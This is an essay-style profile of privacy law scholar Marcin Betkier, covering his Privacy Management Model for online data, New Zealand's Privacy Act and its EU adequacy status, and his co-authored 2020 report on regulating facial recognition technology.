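# Marcin Betkier: from computing and law in Poland to privacy law in Wellington

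## Education, industry work and appointment in Wellington

Marcin Betkier is a legal scholar at Te Herenga Waka—Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand. He mainly studies data privacy law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people, and also works on technology and competition law. He holds degrees in computer science and law from Warsaw and spent 15 years in the information and communications technology industry before becoming an academic. He completed a doctorate in Wellington in 2018 and joined the law faculty the same year. Since then he has turned his thesis into a book, co-written a report on facial recognition and chaired the Privacy Foundation New Zealand, a volunteer body that campaigns on privacy.

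### Warsaw and the years in industry

The fullest public account of his early career is a short profile in *V.Alum 2018*, the Victoria University of Wellington law faculty's magazine for its graduates. It lists a master's degree in computer science from Warsaw University of Technology, and a master's degree in law and postgraduate MBA studies at Koźmiński University, a private university in Warsaw. The profile gives no dates for these studies, so it is unclear whether he studied law before he went into industry or while he was working there.

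Even less information is available about Betkier's years in industry. The profile lists 15 years in the ICT sector in technical, commercial and legal roles, but his public profiles give no employers, job titles or dates. They mention no post at a Polish regulator, though his research interests in market regulation and competition law might suggest one. They also don't state which country he worked in, and his Warsaw degrees don't establish this. His author profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists his fields of interest but nothing about his earlier career.

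In *Protecting online privacy*, an article first published on the news site Newsroom and republished by the university, Betkier wrote that he became aware of "the tensions around private information" while working in ICT. He was troubled by how online marketers and retailers used that information, and decided to make online privacy the subject of a doctorate. He says most internet users will recognise the tension. People want the benefits of online services, and the modern economy runs partly on personal data, but anyone who goes online risks losing control over who holds their details and who knows their browsing habits. He wrote this account in retrospect, after his book had come out, and names no company or incident that prompted his interest.

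His later proposal for online privacy combines a business model, technical tools and new laws. This combination seems to reflect his commercial, technical and legal jobs, though that is a guess.

### The doctorate and the lectureship

Nicole Moreham and Susy Frankel supervised the doctorate, and between them covered both privacy and the online setting in which Betkier wanted to protect it. Moreham, a specialist in privacy law, argued in an interview in the same issue of the alumni magazine that the law protects privacy because it is a fundamental part of a person's autonomy and dignity. On that view, a breach is a loss in itself, whether or not it causes distress. Someone who photographs an unconscious patient naked in hospital and posts the picture online has wronged the patient, even if the patient never finds out. Frankel works on intellectual property, and Victoria University of Wellington's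 *Research Areas for PhD and LLM supervision* also lists her under international trade law. In 2017 she co-edited a book on intellectual property and the regulation of the internet.

The thesis, *Moving beyond consent in data privacy law*, argues that consent is a poor way to authorise online services to use a person's data, because the use is continuous. Betkier's book *Privacy online, law and the effective regulation of online services* (2019) grew out of the thesis, and the book's library record dates the thesis to 2018.

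He seems to have moved from doctoral research to a permanent post in 2018. In May the Privacy Foundation thanked him in a submission to Parliament as a "legal researcher", in a list that gave Moreham's university title. By the end of the year the alumni magazine described him as Dr Betkier, lecturer, and in it the dean, Mark Hickford, welcomed him as one of four new permanent academics. The others were Zoë Prebble (criminal law), Ruiping Ye (land law and the Chinese legal system) and Michelle Zang (international economic law).

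When he arrived, Betkier was working on the book and on research into how to bring New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993 up to the level of protection that European law calls "adequate". That research concerned how two rather different bodies of law fit together.

### The Privacy Act and the GDPR

The Privacy Act is New Zealand's general law on personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person. It applies to "agencies", which include almost any organisation, public or private, that handles such information. The core of the Act is a short list of information privacy principles, which apply from the time information is collected. An agency may collect only what it needs for a lawful purpose, and must do so fairly. It must keep the information secure and let people see and correct what it holds about them. Other principles limit how it may use the information and whom it may share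 it with. The Privacy Commissioner, an independent official, oversees compliance with the Act.

The Act protects information only if it is about an identifiable person. Betkier later questioned this limit. Betkier, Mazey and Baptista (2021), in *Is the current definition of personal information enough to protect individuals*, took up an argument by the privacy consultant Anna Johnston, who worries that a company can single a person out and treat them differently without knowing who they are. If she is right, a law that protects only identifiable information fails to address some privacy harms.

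The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on 25 May 2018. Its term "personal data" means much the same as "personal information" in New Zealand law. The two laws differ on consent, meaning a person's agreement to the collection or use of their information, which people online usually give by accepting a service's terms. Under the GDPR, an organisation may handle personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, including consent. New Zealand's Act has no such requirement, and an agency with a lawful need for information can often collect it without asking for agreement. Consent, which the Act calls authorisation, matters mostly as an exception that lets an agency do something a principle would otherwise forbid, such as handing a record to another organisation.

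The GDPR also gives people rights that the New Zealand Act does not. One is erasure, the right to have an organisation delete their data in some circumstances. Another is portability, the right to take their data away in a usable form. The Privacy Foundation gives the example of a person who moves the whole contents of a social media profile to a competing platform, perhaps one with better privacy protection. Portability makes it harder for a large company to keep users simply because it holds their data.

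European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner cannot issue fines, and even under the present Act a court can impose at most NZ$10,000 for an offence. Low fines are one of the features that Rijo (2026) highlights for readers in the advertising industry in *Explaining New Zealand Privacy Act 2020*.

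### What an adequacy finding does

New Zealand is free to keep its own rules, but European law restricts the export of personal data. A European company that wants to send customer records outside the European Economic Area normally has to arrange extra safeguards, such as special contract terms with the recipient. These safeguards are not needed if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has made an adequacy finding for the destination country. An adequacy finding is a formal decision that the country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, a phrase Rijo (2026) quotes in *Explaining data adequacy*.

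The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Reports on New Zealand adequacy to the European Commission* explains the adequacy finding to the public as a judgement that New Zealand's legislation differs from Europe's but that its outcomes "are similar and can be trusted". Few countries have this status. Canada has it but Australia does not, according to the Office's *Providing an adequate level of data protection*, and no other country in New Zealand's time zone has it. The Office sees a commercial advantage in this for firms that move data processing around the world to follow the working day.

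New Zealand had won its adequacy finding on 19 December 2012, but there was still reason in 2018 to research how to reach adequacy. The Commission had made the decision under the Data Protection Directive of 1995, an older and less demanding European law that the GDPR repealed. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *19th Supplementary Report to EC Jan June 2024* (2024) explains that Article 45(9) of the GDPR keeps such decisions in force until the Commission amends, replaces or repeals them. New Zealand therefore still had its status in 2018, but it had earned it under the old test, with a statute that was by then 25 years old.

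Parliament was already working on a replacement. Public submissions on the Privacy Bill closed on 24 May 2018, the day before the GDPR took effect, and Privacy Foundation New Zealand's submission, *Justice Committee of Parliament* (2018), carries that date. It thanks Betkier among several members who contributed ideas, but the arguments are the Foundation's, and no particular one can safely be attributed to him. They show what was at issue in his project. The Foundation supported the Bill but thought it would not do enough to ensure that New Zealand kept its adequacy. It asked for a right to portability, higher fines, a ban on identifying people from anonymised data, and a duty on agencies to show that they comply with the law. It also wanted the Act to cover overseas companies that do business in New Zealand. At the time, Facebook and the Privacy Commissioner disagreed about whether the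 Act applied to Facebook.

As part of its case, the Foundation warned that if New Zealand lost its status, the cost of aligning with European law might be crippling for small and medium-sized businesses. It gave no figure for that cost with the warning.

### The 2020 Act and the 2025 amendment

The new Privacy Act came into force on 1 December 2020. It kept the principles and strengthened their enforcement. Agencies now have to report serious privacy breaches to the Commissioner and to the people affected. The Commissioner can issue compliance notices ordering agencies to fix problems, and can make binding decisions when an agency refuses to let people see their own information. The Act also tightened the rules on sending information overseas and created new criminal offences. It came close to what the Foundation had wanted on two points. It covers overseas companies that carry on business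 in New Zealand, and it requires agencies to report a breach when it is reasonable to believe that the breach has caused serious harm or is likely to do so.

The Privacy Bill left out much of the European model. The then Privacy Commissioner had argued for civil penalties, erasure, portability and transparency about algorithmic decisions. The parliamentary committee adopted none of these, according to *Playing a short game on the Privacy Bill*, a commentary by the law firm Chapman Tripp. The firm also said the Ministry of Justice had indicated in its report on the Bill that further reform along these lines might be necessary to keep EU adequacy.

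In January 2024 the European Commission finished reviewing the 11 adequacy decisions that predated the GDPR, and MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *New Zealand maintains ‘adequacy’ status under the GDPR* (2024) reported that New Zealand had kept its status. The country did not have to copy the GDPR's whole list of rights, so the gloomier warnings of 2018 look overdone on that point. But the Commission was judging the 2020 Act, so its review does not show whether the 1993 Act, which Betkier had set out to update, would have passed.

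The next change dealt with a gap in the rules on notice. Under the older principle, an agency had to notify people only when it collected information from them directly, not when it obtained their details from another company. The GDPR requires notice in both cases. RNZ (2022), the public broadcaster, reported that Cabinet had agreed in principle to close the gap. It also reported a warning in Cabinet papers of "more onerous safeguards" for firms dealing with Europe if adequacy lapsed. The Privacy Commissioner and the Privacy Foundation both backed the change, the Foundation less because of trade than because many people would otherwise never know that anyone had harvested their data.

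Parliament passed the Privacy Amendment Act in 2025, adding a new principle, IPP 3A, which has applied since 1 May 2026. It requires an agency that collects personal information indirectly to tell the person concerned, subject to exceptions such as where the person already knows. This helps people in practice because, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) noted when the amendment passed, those who know which organisations hold their information can ask for access to it or have it corrected.

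New Zealand still has its adequacy status, and the Commissioner's office sends the European Commission an update every six months. The twenty-second covered the second half of 2025. Debate over the Privacy Act continues in New Zealand. In November 2026 the present Commissioner, Michael Webster, called for a modernised Act in a statement that LiveNews.co.nz published as *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026). He said compliance remained too low and cited a survey by his office in which 73 per cent of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches and 70 per cent supported a power to audit organisations. The Foundation's 2018 list had included higher fines and a duty to demonstrate compliance.

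## The doctoral thesis and book: managing privacy instead of consenting once

Betkier's thesis and book argue that people should be able to manage what online services do with their data for as long as the services hold it. At present, people mostly agree to everything at the start and have little say afterwards. An early version of the argument appeared in the 2016 article *Individual Privacy Management*. The thesis followed in 2018, and Betkier then extended and revised it for the book.

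### Why agreeing once does not work

In the chapter *What is Data Privacy and What is the Role of Consent?* (2019), Betkier defines data privacy as informational self-determination: individuals decide what data others collect about them and how they use it. He describes it as a process of "controlled self-revelation". People reveal themselves a little at a time, and online they do so almost constantly. Searches leave a browsing history, shopping leaves a record of purchases, and a phone produces location and sensor readings.

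Consent fits badly with a process like this because the user gives it once, usually before the service has collected much. The user cannot know what data will build up over the next five years, or what the company will be able to do with it by then. Betkier also distinguishes data from information, which is data that somebody has interpreted in a context and with some knowledge. So a person can hand over quite dull data, and a company that knows more can infer something sensitive from it.

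The service also has more power than the user in the transaction itself. Victoria University of Wellington (2020) recirculated the 2016 article with an abstract in which Betkier describes a "crisis of consent". He argues that people have difficulty weighing the drawbacks and benefits of handing over data, and that the design of the online environment favours the stronger party. The company builds the screen on which the user agrees, and it knows what it collects and why, while the user mostly doesn't. Rhoen (2016) gave an economic explanation in *Beyond consent*. A company writes its terms once and uses them with every customer, whereas each customer would have to spend time working out what they mean and can't change them anyway, so it is fairly sensible not to read them.

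Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out in *The role of consent in an algorithmic society* (2022) that consent is the only legal ground in the GDPR that does not require the handling of data to be necessary for something. This makes consent attractive to companies that want more data than their services need, because they can ask for it and many users will agree.

Betkier's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that took data from millions of Facebook profiles for use in political advertising. In the Newsroom article that Victoria University of Wellington republished, he wrote that the case showed how easily companies can abuse consent and purpose limitation on a mass scale. Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an unrelated one. The data came from a personality-quiz app that gathered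 information from the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. The people who installed it had consented, at least on paper, which supports Betkier's case against consent. But the example is also a problem for any remedy built on individual choice, since most of the people affected had never used the app.

### Controlling, organising and planning

Betkier proposes replacing the single agreement with the Privacy Management Model. He took its functions from the classical school of business management. Henri Fayol, the French engineer most associated with that school, divided a manager's work into five functions: planning, organising, commanding, coordinating and controlling. Betkier's model applies three of these to a person's dealings with online services.

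Controlling covers the decisions that most people would recognise as privacy choices. A person should be able to decide which types of data a service collects and what it uses each of them for. They should also be able to monitor that use, delete the data, and take all of it to another provider. *Moving beyond consent in data privacy law* treats consent as a possible part of controlling. A user could still agree to a particular use, but this would be one decision among many, and the user could change it later.

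Organising makes those decisions possible. The provider has to sort the data it holds and the ways it uses them into categories and show all of these to the user, who also needs a standard screen for giving instructions. Betkier also wants a standard programming interface, so that another company's software can give the same instructions on the user's behalf. Without these standards, someone with accounts at thirty services would face thirty different sets of menus.

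Planning concerns the longer term. A person sets their own policy, for example that no service may use their location for advertising, and revises it when their views change. The policy has to be stable, so a provider must preserve it even when it updates its terms. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the company writes the privacy policy and the user accepts it.

The GDPR already supplies some of this, mainly for the controlling function, through its rights to erasure and portability. In *How to Construct Laws for Privacy Management* (2019), Betkier compares the regulation with each function and describes the extra measures needed. Organising and planning look like the more original parts of the model. People need to see what data there is before they can make much use of a right to delete it.

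### Administrators, technical tools and law

Betkier does not expect services to offer any of this by themselves. In *Economic Regulation of ‘Data Markets’* (2019), he rejects the view that markets in personal data will correct their own faults, and rules out self-regulation. He therefore proposes a new kind of business, the Personal Information Administrator, a third party that helps people understand what services do with their data and manage it. Its monitoring and advice should make users respond more to how companies treat their data, as shoppers respond to prices. Betkier calls this "data sensitivity". He would also add portability and protection against uncontrolled tracking, in which data leak to parties the user has never heard of.

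The administrator can do little without suitable technology. Betkier argues in *The Architecture of Privacy Management* (2019) that the imbalance of power comes from the design of online services, whatever the law is, so part of the remedy must be in the design too. A person's decision must pass through the administrator to the provider's computers without changing meaning. This requires a policy language, a formal notation that software can read. Many already exist, and Betkier looks for the best of them instead of inventing another. Enforcement tools then make the provider's systems follow the instruction, and accountability tools show that the provider has met its obligations. The data can stay in the provider's systems throughout.

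Betkier discusses law last in the book, comparing it to the hammer needed to build a wooden fence. He examines the privacy laws of Europe, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which all rest on Fair Information Practice Principles, a family of rules from the 1970s about how organisations should handle data. He objects that this approach is procedural. A company can give notice, obtain agreement and keep to its stated purpose while leaving the user with no real choice. In one of Rhoen's examples, the GDPR lets a company keep identifiable data only as long as necessary, but the company that drafts the contract can also define the purpose, and so largely decides what is necessary.

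In place of the procedural model, Betkier wants an overarching legal principle of informational self-determination, which he describes as a "substantive, positive liberty". Detailed statutes under it would require the functions of his own model. He thought this was possible in Europe and that European law was perhaps already moving that way. In a dispute, the principle would presumably let a court ask whether the person was in a position to decide anything, instead of the procedural question of whether the company gave notice and obtained consent.

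### An illustration

The following hypothetical example is not from Betkier's book. Hana lives in Wellington and uses an overseas shopping app, where she also posts reviews and follows friends. She has signed up with an administrator and told it that the app may use her purchase history for deliveries and recommendations but may not pass it to advertisers.

The administrator turns this into an instruction that software can read and sends it to the app's operator. The operator must already have sorted its records so that "purchase history" and "advertisers" correspond to something in its systems. It then has to block that use and give the administrator evidence of the block to check.

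Some months later Hana is pregnant and would rather the app did not detect this. Rhoen mentions that companies can detect a pregnancy from a change in buying patterns, so her worry is realistic. She withdraws permission for recommendations, and the administrator sends the change to the operator, which then has to stop analysing her purchases to make recommendations.

Then she moves to a rival app. The old operator must export her reviews, contacts and order history in a form the rival can read, and the rival must apply her existing policy from the first day. Finally, she asks the old operator to delete her data. It erases its copies, except any records tax law requires it to keep, and confirms this to the administrator.

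Without legal backing, an administrator could do little more than make requests on Hana's behalf, and the scheme could fail at almost any of these steps. The operator could refuse to deal with administrators, and would have good commercial reasons to. It could accept Hana's instruction and then close her account because it offers the app only with advertising. Betkier wants to restrict this kind of bundling, in which a service depends on blanket consent. The operator could also rename its categories so that her policy no longer matched anything, or hand over her order history as scanned pages. It might claim that New Zealand law does not apply to it, which is why Betkier wants privacy management laws to cover services from abroad. New Zealand's present Act would not give Hana the general rights to portability and erasure that she relies on at the end.

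### New Zealand as a home for administrators

Betkier has suggested that New Zealand's IT companies could do this work for people in other countries. In the Newsroom article, he cited the country's reputation for transparency, trust and low corruption, and its diverse, mostly tolerant society with varied expectations of privacy. He wrote that firms could build on that reputation, "a bit like Switzerland with its banking system".

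New Zealand's adequacy status would make it easier for such firms to take on European users. A good reputation would attract customers, but European law would have to make an American platform obey an administrator in Wellington acting for someone in Germany. Swiss banks, too, had a strict secrecy law as well as a reputation. Betkier's article does not estimate the size of the possible market, and the suggestion is best read as an idea for discussion.

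### Objections to managing one's own privacy

In *Can the obstacles to privacy self-management be overcome?* (2017), Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi examined what they called consent intermediaries, new services much like Betkier's administrators, including digi.me and Cozy Cloud. They identified eight obstacles that stop people from managing their own privacy and asked how far an intermediary could remove each one. This comes close to a test of Betkier's proposal, although the article is not about him.

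Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi thought three of the obstacles were solvable in practice: consents that last indefinitely, terms nobody can negotiate, and the number of decisions. An intermediary could remind people to revisit old choices, bargain for many users at once and group small decisions into larger ones. It could ease some other problems but not solve them. Companies would still infer new data from old and pass data to unforeseen parties, and people would still have limited powers of judgement. They thought the last two obstacles could not be overcome as long as privacy remains a matter for individuals: social pressure to join in, and the fact that data about one person are often data about others.

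An obvious worry about replacing one click with continuous management is that people would have to make too many decisions. Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi cite an estimate that a person would need 80 to 300 hours to get to know the privacy policies of all the websites they visit in a year. They also cite a European survey in which only 18 per cent of respondents said they read such policies in full. Betkier answers that the administrator supplies expertise, and that planning lets people set general rules that determine the details.

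This is a reasonable answer, and Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi favour something similar, but it raises a problem for a theory founded on autonomy. The more an administrator simplifies, the more the designer of its standard settings makes the real decisions, yet explaining everything would put the burden back on users. Someone who picks "cautious" from a menu of three has perhaps not decided very much, although she is better off than someone clicking through a cookie banner. People who are content with their current services may also not bother with an administrator at all.

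Betkier speaks of a viable "business model", but he does not say in his published summaries who would pay the administrator, and each option has a problem. Many users may be unwilling or unable to pay a fee. An administrator paid by the services would have a reason to be lenient with them, and one that made money from its clients' data would become another of the companies it was meant to restrain. Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi warn that an intermediary could nudge users towards its own ends, and that its store of preferences would attract attackers. Betkier also saw a need to control administrators, and his legal proposals include restrictions on them and their activities.

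Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, would put the cost on the platforms. They would offer a free service with a more private default setting and would have to compensate users for sharing more data. Users could also pay to share no data and see no advertisements. This changes the platforms' incentives without an administrator, but it also gives people on low incomes the strongest reason to sell their privacy.

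Betkier's model has most trouble with harms that a person's own choices cannot prevent. Pałka (2020), in *Data Management Law for the 2020s*, argues that each person's disclosure harms others, because companies use it to make inferences about other people and may then act on those inferences, for instance through price discrimination that is hard to detect. In the illustration, Hana's list of contacts is also data about her friends. The app learned what to look for in her purchases from those of other pregnant customers, and the pattern will remain after she deletes her account. The friends of people who took the Facebook quiz were in a similar position, so Betkier's leading example partly involves a kind of harm that his model handles badly.

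The book covers harm to social values as well as to individuals, including the possibility that targeted messages tip elections. Betkier approaches this wider harm through the individual because he thinks a free democracy needs free and autonomous people. He may well be right, but his approach still doesn't protect people from what others disclose.

Rhoen's own remedy is consumer protection law, which requires less of the individual. Under the EU's Unfair Terms Directive, a term that the customer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties. A ban on such terms can help customers who never read them and never hire an administrator, but Rhoen thought it would work only if member states put more effort into enforcement. It would do little for Hana's friends either, since they are not parties to her contract. It could, however,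 complement Betkier's scheme by removing the worst terms before anyone has to manage them.

### Later schemes and the book's reception

Several later schemes resemble parts of Betkier's proposal, but there is no evidence that he influenced them, and some of the ideas predate his book. For example, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *OPC report to the Minister of Justice under Section 26* recommended a right to portability for New Zealand before the GDPR took effect.

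The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 set rules for data intermediaries, which connect people and organisations that hold data with those that want to use it. As adopted, it barred them from using the data for their own purposes, which partly addresses the worry about whom they serve. But it did not require platforms to take continuing instructions from intermediaries, as Betkier's model would. Neutrality also does not remove the risk, noted by Schauer and Schnurr (2023), that combining detailed datasets can reveal who people are even when each dataset is anonymous.

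Bruegel (2025) recommended improving the GDPR with machine-readable consent notices and real-time data transfers. These tools are close to Betkier's, but the think tank wanted them mainly to reduce the cost of reusing data.

New Zealand's Customer and Product Data Act 2025 lets customers have a business share the data it holds about them with an accredited third party. According to *Championing Transparent Data Use and Active Agency* (2026), a position paper from the technology users' association TUANZ, the scheme has begun in banking and electricity, where people can use it to find better deals. TUANZ wants to extend it to other sectors and introduce a universal opt-out signal for withdrawing consent to tracking across platforms. The Act provides one part of what Betkier calls controlling, the ability to move data. It would not yet help Hana with her shopping app, and it does not let bank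 customers set a lasting policy on how the bank itself uses their data.

Esteves and Verborgh (2025), in *Lifting the Cage of Consent*, share much of Betkier's diagnosis. They observe that companies ask for permission up front because they don't trust customers to agree later, when the data is needed. They propose replacing consent with long-term relationships of trust that companies and customers would build and revise with the help of technology. They disagree with Betkier about what the law should do. In their view, the GDPR's penalties have made it costly to handle data honestly, while the largest companies can treat fines as a business expense, so the priority should be to make privacy-friendly conduct cheaper. If they are right, requiring every provider to build the tools in Betkier's model could burden well-meaning small firms most. However, Betkier does propose limits on the regulation's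 scope, and he also wants personal data to remain useful to the economy.

The reception of Betkier's book is hard to assess. By one count eight later works cite it, but no independent review has been found. The praise quoted in his own biography is part of how he presents his work, so it can't replace a review.

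## The 2020 report on facial recognition and its co-authors

In *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* (Lynch, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), Betkier and three co-authors asked how the country should regulate facial recognition technology (FRT). FRT turns a picture of a face into a template and compares it with stored templates. In Betkier's book, people at least click on something before a service takes their data, but FRT can be used on anyone who walks past a camera. The co-authors were mainly concerned with use by the state, especially the police, although much of the later public argument has been about supermarkets.

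### The authors and their method

Betkier's three co-authors all worked on criminal law. Nessa Lynch, then an associate professor at Victoria University of Wellington, specialised in youth justice and had led a three-year study of how police collect and keep suspects' DNA. Liz Campbell, a professor at Monash University in Melbourne, was an expert on biometric evidence and sat on a group that advises British ministers on the ethics of biometrics. Joe Purshouse of the University of East Anglia had written his doctorate on whether English law protects the privacy of people under police surveillance. He and Campbell had suggested in 2019 that police use of facial recognition in England and Wales might be unlawful, because no domestic law authorised it.

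Betkier was the data privacy specialist among the four authors, and the only one whose biography lists a computing degree. The four made the recommendations jointly and don't say who wrote which part. The chapter on existing law is closest to Betkier's earlier work, since in it they compare the Privacy Act with the GDPR and doubt the value of consent, but attributing it to him would be a guess.

The Law Foundation, which funds legal research, paid for the work through its Information Law and Policy Project. The team reviewed the literature, listed current uses of FRT and wrote an issues paper. In October 2019 they held a workshop in Wellington with the police, the Privacy Commissioner, the Law Commission, several government departments and people from the private sector. Two experts came from abroad: Clare Garvie of Georgetown University, who had studied American police databases, and Rachel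 Dixon, a privacy regulator from the Australian state of Victoria. Covid-19 slowed the writing. Colleagues from universities and the public sector reviewed the recommendations before the report came out in November 2020.

### How the technology works

A facial recognition system first collects images, perhaps from a live camera or a store of passport photographs. Software finds the faces in them and scales, rotates and aligns each one so that faces photographed from different angles can be compared. It then extracts each face's distinguishing features and stores them as a template. An algorithm compares the template with others on a list or in a database. If it finds a match, the system may alert a member of staff or act automatically. The organisation may later reuse, disclose or delete the images and templates.

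Lynch and colleagues thought the main legal problems might lie in where the pictures came from, who can access them later and whether anyone deletes them, rather than in the comparison itself.

They distinguished three uses of facial recognition. Verification compares one face with one stored image, as an airport SmartGate does when it checks a traveller against a passport. Identification compares a face with many others, as when the police run faces from video footage against a watchlist. Categorisation infers something about a person, such as their sex, ethnicity or mood, without necessarily identifying them. In *Facial recognition at 29 Foodstuffs North Island stores*, an investigation for the consumer group Consumer NZ, O'Shea (2022) gives the example of a start-up in the Philippines that put tablets in taxis to choose advertisements by the passenger's appearance and mood.

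The authors treated faces differently from fingerprints and DNA because a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person knowing, and because people can't take part in ordinary life without showing their faces. New Zealand had rules for particular situations, such as photographs of people in police custody, but no general legislation on facial images. However, the Law Commission, which the authors cite, had pointed out that DNA contains much more personal information.

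### Why the authors found the law too weak

Under the Privacy Act, a company or public body could install facial recognition technology if it followed the privacy principles, and the authors thought none of those principles was a serious obstacle. The Act protected all personal information equally, so a face template got no more protection than a postal address. It also mostly dealt with harm after it happened. The authors wanted rules that would apply earlier, partly because people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password.

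The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as a special category, and a company using FRT commercially will usually need explicit consent. European regulators therefore expect a "controlled environment". For example, a system might scan a face only after the person has pressed a button. There must also be another way in, at no extra cost, for anyone who declines. A shop would find it hard to meet that standard with a camera that scans everybody at the door, though EU countries can vary the rules, and the Netherlands has relaxed them for security purposes.

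The authors shared the doubts about consent in Betkier's book but called it the best-known legal tool for exercising autonomy over one's data. This view of consent is slightly more favourable than the title of his thesis, though his own model also included consent.

Consent makes less sense when the state collects the information, because a public authority needs it to do its job whether or not people agree. In such cases the authors relied on oversight, openness and the privacy impact assessment, a study of how a project will affect people's privacy and how to reduce the harm.

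They also doubted that the courts would solve the problem. In *Bridges*, the first British legal challenge to FRT, Mr Bridges objected to South Wales Police comparing faces from live cameras with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled partly in his favour in 2020. It held that police officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, that their impact assessment was inadequate, and that they had never properly checked the software for racial or sex bias. But it also found the interference with privacy proportionate and did not require a new statute. The authors called the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" because the police could largely fix these problems by rewriting their policies. They thought other safeguards mattered even more in New Zealand, because people there have a weaker route to court than Mr Bridges had.

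### The fifteen recommendations

Three of the recommendations would change the law on biometric information, which is information from a person's body or behaviour that can identify them. The authors wanted legislation to make it a special category with stricter protection. They also wanted people to have rights to object to the use of their personal information, have it erased and move it elsewhere. These rights would cover much more than facial information. The third recommendation was for the Privacy Commissioner to issue a code of practice, which can tighten the Act's principles for one kind of information without a new statute. Such codes already existed for health information and credit reporting.

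Four recommendations concerned oversight. The authors proposed a biometrics commissioner similar to Scotland's, who might work within the Privacy Commissioner's office. The commissioner could check that the police destroy photographs of people they decide not to charge and people who are acquitted, since nobody independent was checking this. The authors also wanted independent oversight of the police image database and of police experiments with new technology, and a way to enforce the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary set of principles that government agencies adopted in July 2020.

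A police trial earlier that year shows why they worried about experiments. A unit had tried out Clearview AI, which searches around three billion pictures gathered from the open web, without getting clearance from senior management or consulting the Privacy Commissioner. Its members uploaded pictures of police staff and suspects, and got one successful match. The police tightened their rules on trials in September 2020, before the report came out, but the authors still wanted someone from outside involved.

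Another three recommendations were about transparency. The authors wanted state agencies to be open about their use of FRT, most of which journalists and researchers had brought to light. They also wanted clear limits on agreements to share facial images, and argued that the police should not be able to run general searches of the passport and driver licence databases. They went into most detail on privacy impact assessments. Some of the assessments they had read examined a project's effect on the agency's own systems instead of on people. The Department of Internal Affairs had done no assessment when it replaced its passport recognition system, arguing that this was only a replacement. The authors wanted the law to require an assessment for every high-risk project. The agency would have to show that the project was necessary and proportionate, and publish at least a summary of the assessment.

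The remaining five recommendations concerned police use, where a wrong decision can deprive somebody of their liberty. The police system held about two million images, including around 250,000 of people with firearms licences. The authors questioned why somebody who had applied for a licence should appear in searches for suspects. They recommended reviewing which images the police keep, requiring a threshold such as reasonable suspicion before an officer runs a comparison, and considering a statute on biometrics in policing.

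They also called for a formal moratorium on live recognition by the police, the use they considered most harmful to rights. The police had said they didn't plan to use it, but they had recently bought a system that could do it, and no law prohibited it. The authors thought this assurance depended too much on who was leading the police at the time. Their last recommendation was to limit any state use in public places to serious crime and specific locations, and to require reasonable suspicion and independent authorisation. The police did not want regulation to slow their response to threats.

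### Police policy after the report

The police later commissioned Lynch and another researcher, Andrew Chen, to review their use of FRT. Kohere (2022) reported in *Why the Privacy Commissioner has done an about-turn on facial recognition technology* that in late 2021 the police decided not to use live recognition until they fully understood its security, privacy, legal and ethical effects. This decision was part of a plan to adopt Lynch and Chen's recommendations. Lynch worked on both the 2020 report and this review, but the police were responding to the review, in which Betkier had no reported part.

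In December 2022, the police had a policy close to the moratorium the four authors had asked for. But it was the police's own policy, and they would decide when they understood the effects well enough to end it.

Lynch and Chen were also less alarmed than the 2020 authors. They found that current and planned police use was "limited and relatively low risk", with little or no capability to combine the separate image databases. The 2020 authors had warned that police access to other agencies' identity records, together with the new image system, created the architecture for significant surveillance. Some of this difference may come from the teams' access to information, since the earlier team had to rely heavily on official information requests.

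Other events supported the worry about which pictures the police keep. In September 2022 the Privacy Commissioner's office and the police complaints authority found that officers had routinely and unlawfully photographed young Māori. Kohere also describes officers falsely reporting cars as stolen to track them with number plate cameras. In both cases, officers misused tools simpler than FRT despite existing rules.

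### The Privacy Commissioner changes position

In October 2021, almost a year after the report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner considered that the Privacy Act could protect people adequately when organisations used biometrics, but it kept open the option of doing more. In August 2022 it published a consultation paper in which it found a "strong case" for further regulation, and it received about 100 submissions.

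The Privacy Foundation, which Betkier chaired by then, called for a privacy code, arguing that the use of biometric information creates a "high level of risk" for people and society. NZTech, an umbrella group for technology associations, thought neither a code nor further law reform was necessary.

The Foundation and the four authors wanted the same kind of code, but that doesn't show that either changed the regulator's mind. As the authors noted, the Law Commission had already told the Privacy Commissioner in 2011 to consider a biometrics code or guidance.

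### Betkier on supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, the co-operative behind the New World, Pak'nSave and Four Square stores, had been using FRT since at least 2018. By November 2022 it was using FRT in 29 stores, but would not tell O'Shea which ones. Its spokeswoman, Emma Wooster, said retail crime was rising and FRT was one of the few tools that could help stores act early against repeat offenders, including violent ones.

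Betkier told O'Shea that facial recognition technology is "remote biometrics" because it can work without a person's awareness, whereas earlier methods needed some interaction with them. He asked which databases the systems used and how accurately they recognised people from minorities. He also warned of function creep, in which an organisation installs a system for one purpose and later finds another use for it.

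He thought facial recognition could be valid where it was proportionate and did better than a human. He gave the example of a border officer, tired after eight hours of comparing faces with photographs, whose job a machine might do more accurately.

He thought the answer for shops depended on what they sold. Everyone needs food, energy and usually a bank account, so access to these "shouldn't be conditioned on providing biometrics". A fancy bar could do as it liked, because customers could go to a different bar. The same concern with real choice recurs throughout his book. It leads to a stricter position than one based on safeguards, because deleting a scan quickly doesn't give shoppers a choice if they have to submit to it to buy groceries.

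But shop workers have little choice either. Frith Tweedie, a privacy consultant whom O'Shea also interviewed, saw a "tricky balancing exercise" for retailers facing more theft and violence, and emphasised clear signs, security and keeping the data out of marketing. In his published comments, Betkier doesn't say what a supermarket should do about a customer who keeps coming back to threaten staff. He and Tweedie both wanted a public discussion before stores adopted FRT widely.

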